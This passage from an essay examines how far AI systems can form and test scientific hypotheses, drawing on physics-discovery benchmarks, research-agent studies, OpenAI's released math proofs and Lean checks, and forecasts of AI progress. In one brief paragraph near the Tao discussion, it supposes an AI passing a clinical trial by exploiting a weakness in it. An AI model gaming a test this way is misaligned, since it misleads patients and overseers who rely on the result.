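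Astra's testing of its ideas was also visible when ARC Prize let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This process closely resembles conjecture and refutation as Popper described them, even though Astra's parameters were fixed.

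But the games make refutation unusually easy. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the next grid appears at once. A failed prediction therefore means that the player has misunderstood the game, whereas in a laboratory it could also result from a loose cable or an impure sample. ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it does not claim Astra is AGI. Newer models have since appeared, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which led a general ranking by November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. However, ARC-AGI-3 leaves them almost no room to improve on Astra.

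### Invented laws of physics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws of motion. In one, a force periodically reverses direction, and others contain particles that the model can't see. The model chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them, and it receives measurements with random errors of about 5 per cent. After several rounds, it submits a written explanation of the law and a program that predicts motion.

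An attempt passed if the program's normalised prediction error was below 10 per cent and the explanation scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model marked the explanation against a human-written rubric. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 11 models tested, passed 26.4 per cent of the time and passed half of the worlds at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7 per cent of the time.

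GPT-5.5 made the more accurate predictions, but its explanations stopped improving noticeably after four rounds of experiments, while Opus 4.7's were still improving at 16. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. A model can predict well this way without finding the mechanism, as the transformer in the orbit experiment did. Both models did better with experiments they had chosen than with random ones, but they still missed some laws because they had not measured enough. In one attempt, the model failed to detect that a force changed over time because it had sampled too few moments.

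The instructions in *DiscoverPhysics* warn the model that the laws may differ from ours. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, gave no such warning and set no task. They put 12 models in a simulated room and invited them to explore. The models could push or throw the balls and boxes in the room, or build instruments from them. The researchers altered one physical law in 14 of the 15 scenes. A discovery counted only if the final report stated the altered law correctly and the model's own experiments supported every claim.

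Astra made a discovery in 7 of 42 runs (16.7 per cent), and the other 11 models made none. Almost all of Astra's reports had adequate evidence, but most identified only part of the law. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law in 16.7 per cent of runs, but never with enough evidence. The judge was an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which is a reason for some caution about the size of Astra's lead.

In one scene, a red ball feels a constant push northward, and pushing or throwing any object briefly switches that force off. While holding a blue ball, Astra saw the red one start moving again. It postponed the collision test it had planned, measured the delay and found the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan. In another scene, a red and a blue ball changed colour whenever they collided. They might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping to the other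 colour. Astra tested this by colliding two red balls, which would both have turned blue if balls were flipping, but they stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

Astra could evidently design a decisive experiment, but it often stopped experimenting too soon. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit from 100 turns to 500, it still stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions unresolved, and made no more discoveries than before. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6 per cent when they told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue. A person who already suspects something can therefore help the model discover more than it does alone, but even with a clue it failed in most runs.

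Only one scene had ordinary physics, and it tested whether models would make the opposite mistake. Yang and colleagues' judge rejected 36.1 per cent of the reports on this scene because they claimed an altered law or explained ordinary behaviour without enough support. One model concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball had travelled farther across it, but the ball was already moving before each push.

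### What agents do with the evidence they collect

A final report doesn't show how often a model ignored a result along the way. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined the steps agents took in more than 25,000 runs on tasks in eight scientific areas. In one task, an agent has a limited amount of sample and must identify unknown metal ions by adding reagents, heating the solution or testing the colour of a flame.

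The researchers had a language model label each step in a selection of the records as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment. It then drew links between the steps, so that a refuted idea, for instance, appeared as a loop from hypothesis to test to update. They looked for patterns in the resulting graphs:

| Pattern | Share of runs in which it appeared |
|---|---|
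| The agent collected evidence and didn't use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and didn't test it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| A refutation led the agent to revise a belief | 26% |
| Several independent tests supported one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68 per cent figure is the share of runs in which agents left some evidence unused, not the share of evidence they ignored. An agent whose first idea is right may have nothing to revise, and some tasks only required it to carry out a known procedure. Agents left evidence unused in 82 per cent of runs on those tasks, but also in 60 per cent of runs on tasks like identifying ions, which depend on using the evidence. Human scientists overlook results too, and the figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same count for people.

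Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of a successful run. On routine procedures, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Changing the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent, made little difference.

The models in this study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all out of date by late 2026. Astra's well-supported reports in the simulated room suggest that the newest models can handle evidence better, but Claude Opus 5's unsupported reports suggest that the problem remains.

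### Open-ended research

In the experiments described so far, the model had to find an answer that somebody had hidden. Researchers usually have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own computing, and extra computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed its work.

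The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But both authors rejected the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents also gave up good ideas too easily. The agent working on data tables tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. With 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist, rather than designing a better test. One reviewer called that claim "a huge leap".

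The agent should have revised its estimate much less after a weak test. Suppose an idea has a 20 per cent chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a real effect only 30 per cent of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls only to 0.14/0.94, or about 15 per cent. The Duhem problem arises here again because the experiment may have been poor, a possibility the agents rarely acted on.

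The agents also received repeated criticism from an AI reviewer, which read their drafts through about fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software, the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days but made most of the same mistakes.

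Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents had to produce a paper, so they could not report that they had made no progress. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But a larger test with an older model had a similar result. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five published papers, removed each one's proposed method, and asked an agent running GPT-5 to beat the results that preceded that method. The agent succeeded in 1 of 15 evaluations, even though it had a numerical score to aim for.

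In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It used the term for a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's claim is compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' results, because someone who defines a task well has already decided what to test and what result would settle the question.

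### Where the result of a test ends up

Even when a system tests an idea properly, it can lose the result afterwards. A model's answer depends on two things, its parameters (also called weights) and the text it receives, known as its context:

answer = f(context, weights)

A test result can enter the context, where it affects everything the model writes until the session ends or the software condenses the text. The model can also save the result as a note, which another program adds to the context of a later session. In both cases the weights stay the same, so a model that doesn't receive the note will answer as if the test had never happened. Continual learning, as Sutton and others use the term, changes the weights.

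Sutton and Javed argued in an interview with Sequoia Capital that AI systems need to keep learning while they are in use. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains so many other agents. No agent can learn everything in advance, so it has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Sutton finds it absurd to say that a system has PhD-level expertise when its weights never change while it works.

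Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that self-driving cars learn well in simulators. Javed answered that engineers notice where a simulator differs from real roads and correct it, so the engineers do much of the learning from experience. He wants agents to build their own simulators and correct them the same way.

Huang also suggested that today's assistants do learn, since they store memories about their users and adapt within a conversation. Sutton and Javed's argument leaves room for this, because it shows that an agent must keep adjusting, but the adjustments could be in its notes. The best evidence for this is Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where it learned dozens of unfamiliar games faster than people did while its weights stayed fixed. Storing validated knowledge in notes also lets people read it and delete anything that turns out to be false.

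But the rules of a puzzle game fit into a few lines. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which three leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but didn't get better at it. Kirgis and colleagues' own agents acknowledged explicit rules early on, such as how long to spend exploring, then ignored them as the project went on and the software condensed their context. Longer contexts would help agents keep following such rules, but probably wouldn't help the models with the board game, where they had their notes and couldn't use them to play better.

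Changing the weights has its own risks. Training on new material can overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, although Sutton says it is "totally curable". A false claim is also much harder to find and remove once it is in the weights. A system that keeps training after release therefore needs a way to decide what to learn from.

*Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) proposes letting a model select what to learn from the text it reads. The model measures how badly it predicts each passage, using the same penalty as in pretraining, and skips those it predicts well. For each remaining passage, it writes and answers questions about the mechanism and the implications, then checks whether the answers fit what it has already learned. It trains on the questions and answers that pass.

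Choi tried this on a 14-billion-parameter model with 20 passages of familiar science, 20 reporting real discoveries made after the model's training, and 20 containing plausible falsehoods. The first stage separated all the familiar passages from the others, but the check barely distinguished true discoveries from falsehoods. Of the true discoveries, 14 of 20 passed every question, as did 13 of the 19 false passages that Choi could test. The result could also depend on chance, since one true passage failed after a single question in one run and passed all 18 in another. After further training, the model did significantly better on five questions about the new discoveries and worse on three, with no clear change on 13.

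One would expect this failure from a model checking its own output. A real discovery and a good fabrication are unexpected to a model for the same reason, and it can't reliably tell them apart using what it already knows. The Phronix design has a stricter gate, a deterministic validator, but its store is outside the model. RLVR does change the weights according to external tests, but developers do it before release, on tasks they have prepared. To learn this way after release, a system would need test results from its own work. A programming agent can get some by running its code. Testing the claims in Choi's passages, which covered fields such as medicine and astrophysics, would require someone to check the original measurements or make new ones.

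## How far slow and costly tests limit progress

Making a new measurement can take seconds or decades, depending on the subject, whereas a language model can propose a new hypothesis in minutes. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, says people can now generate thousands of theories about a scientific problem, but still have to verify and evaluate them. How long that takes varies enormously:

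| Claim | Test | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof is valid | Lean checks each step | Seconds to hours |
| A program passes its test cases | A computer runs it | Seconds to hours |
| An alloy reaches a certain strength | A laboratory casts a bar and pulls it | Days |
| A steel will keep its shape for years in a hot boiler | A laboratory loads it at high temperature | Up to 100,000 hours, or 11 years |
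| A cancer drug prolongs life | Doctors run a clinical trial | Several years |
| The Earth moves around the sun | Astronomers look for a yearly shift in nearby stars | Almost 300 years after Copernicus |

Mathematics is at the fast end of this range, so if its results take a long time to become accepted knowledge, slow tests can't be the reason.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from one fixed procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims included a proof of the Unique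 Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

If each family counts as one result, that comes to about 46 days of computing for all 372. If a specialist needs two weeks to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 30 working years.

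Lean can do much of this checking, but only after a person or a model has translated the proof into its formal language. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI had been more careful in August, when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

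OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the October release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. It says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), relaying Scientific American, says experts detected the error that led to the withdrawals. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the 722 released, but that figure includes only errors found in the first few days.

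Outside mathematicians have made slow progress through the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help people judge how often to expect a correct proof from it when Lean hasn't checked the answer.

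The quality of the writing varied too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at did better at citing other people's work. Bad writing delays validation even when a proof is correct, because a specialist may give up on a proof that is badly explained.

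Checking proofs was also slow before AI wrote them. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Referees worked on it for years and still could not certify the whole proof, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Hales then led a project to check it by computer, which finished in 2014. Formalising proofs is much faster now. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours.

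Lean's library still lacks much of modern mathematics. In Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Erdős, models try to solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős and give their proofs in Lean, so no human referee has to decide whether a proof is valid. But one 18-page proof needed 1.2 million lines of Lean, or about 67,000 lines a page, mainly because the paper could cite a deep result that the Lean version had to derive from first principles. Epoch AI treats this as a limitation of any benchmark that requires Lean proofs of open problems. A model might find a correct proof and get no credit because the formalisation was too long to finish. Formalisation should take less work as people and models add to the library, since nobody has to formalise the same theorem twice.

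### When Lean has checked the wrong thing

A Lean proof may establish something other than what the accompanying paper says. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier-Stokes solution didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

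A dispute about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is harder to dismiss. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics, which is part of another prize problem. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. They later released the Lean code.

Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves much less than OpenAI claimed. Roughly speaking, one can sometimes prove that a series of approximations has a limit without proving that the limit has the properties the theory requires. The official description of the problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless other methods establish those properties, and Woit says that OpenAI's model did not establish them. He is a long-standing critic of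 hype in physics and his tone is angry, but anyone can check his objection by comparing two documents. If he is right, Lean correctly verified a theorem that doesn't solve the problem.

Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told a Stanford symposium in spring that people remain responsible for checking that formal statements and definitions express the intended meaning. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) also reports that Buzzard warned about models formalising definitions incorrectly where the library has gaps. Checking a definition usually takes much less time than checking a proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

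### Tao, Hullman and what verification leaves out

Some mathematicians think a correct proof of the right theorem is only part of the job. At the Stanford symposium, Tao said the proper measure of a result is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". He uses the term "proof digestion" for the work of simplifying a proof, explaining it and connecting it with other results.

In his lecture "Math 2.0" at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's release, Tao argued that solving problems had always been a means to other ends, and that blindly optimising for it alone was now harming the long-term health of mathematics. According to Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học*, which describes a version of the talk he gave at Harvard, Tao wants human mathematicians to concentrate on asking new questions, explaining theorems intuitively and directing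 the computer tools. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that he also worries about young mathematicians, who may lose years of work when a model solves their problem first. If many of them leave, fewer people will be able to digest the proofs.

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members avoid using AI in their research, went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. In a statement quoted in the Indian Express article *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, it denied that the release advances mathematics at all.

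Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work by removing some technical difficulties. But he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, and specialists had not yet checked it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. The same page says that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November that he had found with the company's model Claude, and that researchers have verified it. A second-hand news report is not enough support for a claim as important as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

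Tao also imagined an AI-designed cancer treatment that came with a formal certificate of correctness and had passed a phase 3 trial, although nobody understood how the AI had found it, and asked how comfortable people would be taking it. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would of course take it. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, answers that this misses the danger that the AI may have got through the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. She argues that verified results are not knowledge unless somebody is accountable for them, meaning that person can explain what the results rest on and respond to challenges.

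Hullman's argument is convincing about medicine. A two-year trial might miss harm that appears after five years, and somebody who understands how the drug works would have a better idea of where to look. The argument is less convincing about pure mathematics, where a theorem that Lean has checked will not fail in a case nobody tested. A proof in Lean's library counts as validated knowledge even if nobody understands it, though understanding would still help people decide which theorem to prove next.

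### Software that people write but don't use

A programmer can run test cases in minutes, but the tests can't show whether anyone wants the program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. They found no corresponding rise in downloads (study described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

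We would expect some of this gap if coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else a release requires, such as deciding what to build and reviewing and fixing the code, took as long as before. Releases would rise by 30 per cent if that other work had originally taken 64 per cent of the time. The real split is unknown, and coding activity is a poor measure of speed because a developer with an AI assistant may write more code than the job needs.

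The download figures show that a large increase in what developers produce can have little visible effect on what people use, but they don't show that the extra software is worthless. Even if there are 30 per cent more releases, people don't have 30 per cent more time to try them. Downloads may also rise later, once users have found the best of the new programs.

Poor code can also slow later work. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain faded. Their code also became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic code checks, and these problems lasted for as long as the researchers followed the projects. The analysis suggests that the problems helped cause the slowdown. The tools have improved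 a lot since then, so the size of the effect may have changed.

### What automated laboratories have measured

Laboratory work is slower still, and people may disagree about how much of it a model has saved. In September 2026 Reuters reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, it had done much of the slow work before Claude contributed. Claude may still have spotted something the group missed, but it would be misleading to compare Claude's working time with the years a laboratory usually needs.

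Robots can speed up the experiments themselves. In 2020 Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that searched for chemical mixtures that were better at producing hydrogen from water using light. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, and the best mixture it found was six times as active as those it started with. The robot used earlier results to choose each new batch of experiments, and an instrument measured how much hydrogen each mixture produced. This is close to an ideal case, because the test was quick and measured almost exactly what the researchers wanted to improve.

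The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, had the harder task of making inorganic compounds that computer calculations had predicted. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 in 17 days. Software identified each product from the way it scattered X-rays. The following year Josh Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the results and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, they said, the product was probably a disordered version of a known compound. The robots had mixed and heated the powders as instructed, but the software that interpreted the X-ray patterns was an approximate verifier, and human experts took several months to check its conclusions.

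OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger experiment in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, an automated laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to design the next set. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of producing a protein had fallen by 40 per cent. As with the hydrogen robot, an instrument could measure the result quickly. None of these laboratories could have settled a question that requires observing a patient or a boiler for ten years.

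### A limit on how fast a project can go

Suppose a research project spends 60 per cent of its time on producing ideas, designs and code, and 40 per cent on tests. If AI makes the first part g times as fast and the tests take as long as before, the speed-up for the whole project is

speed-up = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/g)

If a project spends 40 per cent of its time on tests and the rest on generation, making generation 10 times as fast makes the whole project 2.2 times as fast. Even if generation becomes instant, the tests still take 40 per cent of the original time, so the speed-up can't exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made a similar argument about computers with many processors. For a project that already spends 90 per cent of its time on tests, instant generation would bring a speed-up of only 11 per cent.

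The limit of 2.5 applies if the project needs as many tests as before, but a system with better hypotheses should need fewer. A laboratory that tests hypotheses one at a time needs ten tests on average to find a right one if one in ten is right, but only four if one in four is right. Testing then takes 16 per cent of the project's original time instead of 40, and the limit rises to 6.25.

Simulation can do the same job more cheaply. Suppose one in ten hypotheses is right, and a simulator passes 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. About 23 per cent of those that pass will be right. The laboratory then needs 4.4 tests on average to find a right one, and the limit is 5.7. But somebody had to measure the simulator's error rates, and they may not hold for materials unlike those it was checked on. A project that moves to unfamiliar materials may have to go back to testing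 most of its ideas.

Laboratories can also run tests at the same time. If each of 20 hypotheses independently has a one-in-ten chance of being right, testing them all together gives an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one right answer in the time of a single test. This costs more, since testing one at a time would take only ten tests on average, and it works only if nobody needs the result of one test to design the next. GPT-5 and Ginkgo tested about 6,000 mixtures in each round, but they still needed six successive rounds. Building more boilers also doesn't let a laboratory find out in one year how a steel behaves after ten years of use.

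Amdahl's law limits how soon a single project finishes, but a field can also start more projects. If the field's laboratories are already busy, though, generating more ideas only lengthens the queue for testing unless the ideas are better or somebody pays for more laboratories.

In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) apply a similar argument to AI systems that improve themselves. They say that if an improvement needs physical tests, the slowest test limits how fast the cycle can go, whatever the computing power. Like LeCun, they argue that errors build up over many steps. If the surroundings respond correctly to an agent 90 per cent of the time at each step, six steps in a row succeed only 53 per cent of the time. If the agent can recognise and retry each failed step once, and the two attempts are independent, the figure rises to 94 per cent. A quick, reliable check makes this possible,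 so their argument is about how soon an agent learns that something has gone wrong.

They propose commercial supply networks as a good source of such checks, because it is clear whether a payment went through or a shipment arrived. They work for Alibaba, which runs some of the largest such networks. These checks are real external tests, but they mostly show whether a transaction worked, which is a small part of what people would want a general intelligence to find out.

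### Tests that nobody can define yet

Faster laboratories do not help if nobody knows what to measure. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, distinguish this problem from slow testing. A drug trial may take years, but doctors know at the start what would count as success. When somebody invents a new concept, the questions that would show its value may not exist yet, because people need the concept to ask them.

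Cao and Yang define a useful new concept by how much it shortens the solutions to a family of problems. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to problem f that a system can find within its search budget, L′(f) the same length once the system has the new concept, and c the length of the concept's definition. The concept pays for itself if

c + sum of L′(f) < sum of L(f)

A new definition must also let the system solve some problems that it couldn't solve before within the same budget. Suppose a definition takes 150 symbols and shortens each solution from 100 symbols to 70. It saves 30 symbols per problem, so it breaks even after five problems, and a judge who had seen only four would reject it.

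The two conditions don't work well together. Cao and Yang give an unsolvable problem an infinite length, so if the family contains one, the right-hand side is infinite and the first condition is almost uninformative. That condition works better if it covers only problems the system could already solve. But the example shows why the judgment of a concept can change as new problems appear, even if each solution is easy to check.

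Entropy, a concept Cao and Yang mention, illustrates the delay. Rudolf Clausius introduced it in 1865 to describe heat and engines. In 1948 Claude Shannon used the same name for a measure of information, which is now part of the mathematics of training language models. Nobody in 1865 could have tested whether entropy would be useful for these later uses, but physicists had a good reason to keep it because it was already useful for engines.

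Some ideas look bad at first by existing tests. In his introduction to an interview with Tao, Patel pointed out that Copernicus's model of the planets initially made worse predictions than Ptolemy's. A system that kept only the more accurate model would have dropped the idea that the Earth moves. Astronomers in 1543 knew that a yearly shift in the apparent positions of nearby stars would support this idea, but nobody had instruments good enough to see one until 1838. But nobody could have specified in advance how valuable the physics that Kepler and Newton built on the idea would be.

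Cao and Yang suggest that an AI system could keep many apparently useless concepts until later work shows which ones matter, as human researchers collectively do. This would probably help, but the system couldn't explore everything, so it would still have to decide what to drop. They also say that no current system can extend its own vocabulary freely. The program DreamCoder does this in part by turning recurring pieces of code into reusable functions, but its designers chose the tasks and the measure of success. Its example weakens the claim that current AI can't invent concepts at all, but not the claim that someone else has to decide which concepts are worth having.

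### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives the best-known argument that contact with the world will keep AI's effects gradual. They use "normal" to mean that people will remain able to control AI and that its effects on the economy and society will take decades. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

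"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the time people and organisations need to adopt and adapt to them. One of its examples is electricity. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Another example is self-driving cars, whose developers have to expand carefully, learn from what happens on the road and expand again. When work is dangerous, developers can't safely collect the data sooner by letting all the failures happen at once.

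Rapid progress in mathematics and programming is consistent with this argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor never said that methods had to improve slowly. The software figures fit their account quite well, since coding rose a lot, releases rose less and use showed no clear rise. OpenAI's manuscripts also fit it, because mathematicians received hundreds of results at once and still have to work through them.

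Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparison with electricity is more open to doubt. An electric motor could not help its owner redesign a factory, whereas an AI system can write training materials, adapt old software and suggest which experiment to run next. Companies can also deploy it through existing computers and networks. Adoption could therefore be much faster than it was for electricity, though not instant. Their argument is strongest for hospitals, power stations and other places where people have good reason to wait for results. It applies less to AI research, where most experiments run on a computer and nobody gets hurt if one fails.

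### What forecasts assume about experiments

This difference between AI research and the rest of the world explains part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has modelled how AI might speed up AI research. In its model, researchers need both computing power to run experiments and labour to code them, and neither can fully replace the other. For one setting of the function that combines them, the model reduces to the same formula as Amdahl's law, with computing power in place of the tests. With that setting, even unlimited coding labour would give only a limited speed-up.

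But the model also includes what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose the most informative experiments. It therefore accounts for the argument that better hypotheses need fewer tests. If AI systems develop much better taste than people, progress can speed up a great deal with the same number of experiments. The forecast depends heavily on whether they will, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research showed little taste.

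In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it grows six- to eightfold in a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts instead of building a model, so each expert could allow for slow tests in their own way. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for a separate group of people with excellent forecasting records was 2047.

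The panel's dates and the AI Futures Project's rapid doubling are about different things, which helps explain why the dates look so late by comparison. For the panel, AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including many in which results take years to appear, such as managing a company or planning a city. Most of the panel also has to agree that this has happened, which requires evidence that people accept. Coding and AI research could be automated long before that. However, the institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

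According to a paper by more than 20 researchers, reported by the Brazilian magazine Exame in September 2026, some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. A simple calculation gives a similar date. METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours in June 2026, although that figure is not robust. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is 5.5 doublings longer. If the time horizon doubles every 4.25 months, it would reach that length in 23 months, in May 2028. With METR's earlier estimate of seven months per doubling, it would take until August 2029.

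An extrapolation like this assumes that whatever slows progress now will slow it just as much later. It also measures a task by how long a skilled person would work on it, which may be much less than the time the task takes from start to finish. A trial that follows patients for five years might take only a few months of work to design and analyse. A system could reach the 2028 milestone, do that work in an afternoon, and still have to wait five years for the patients' results.
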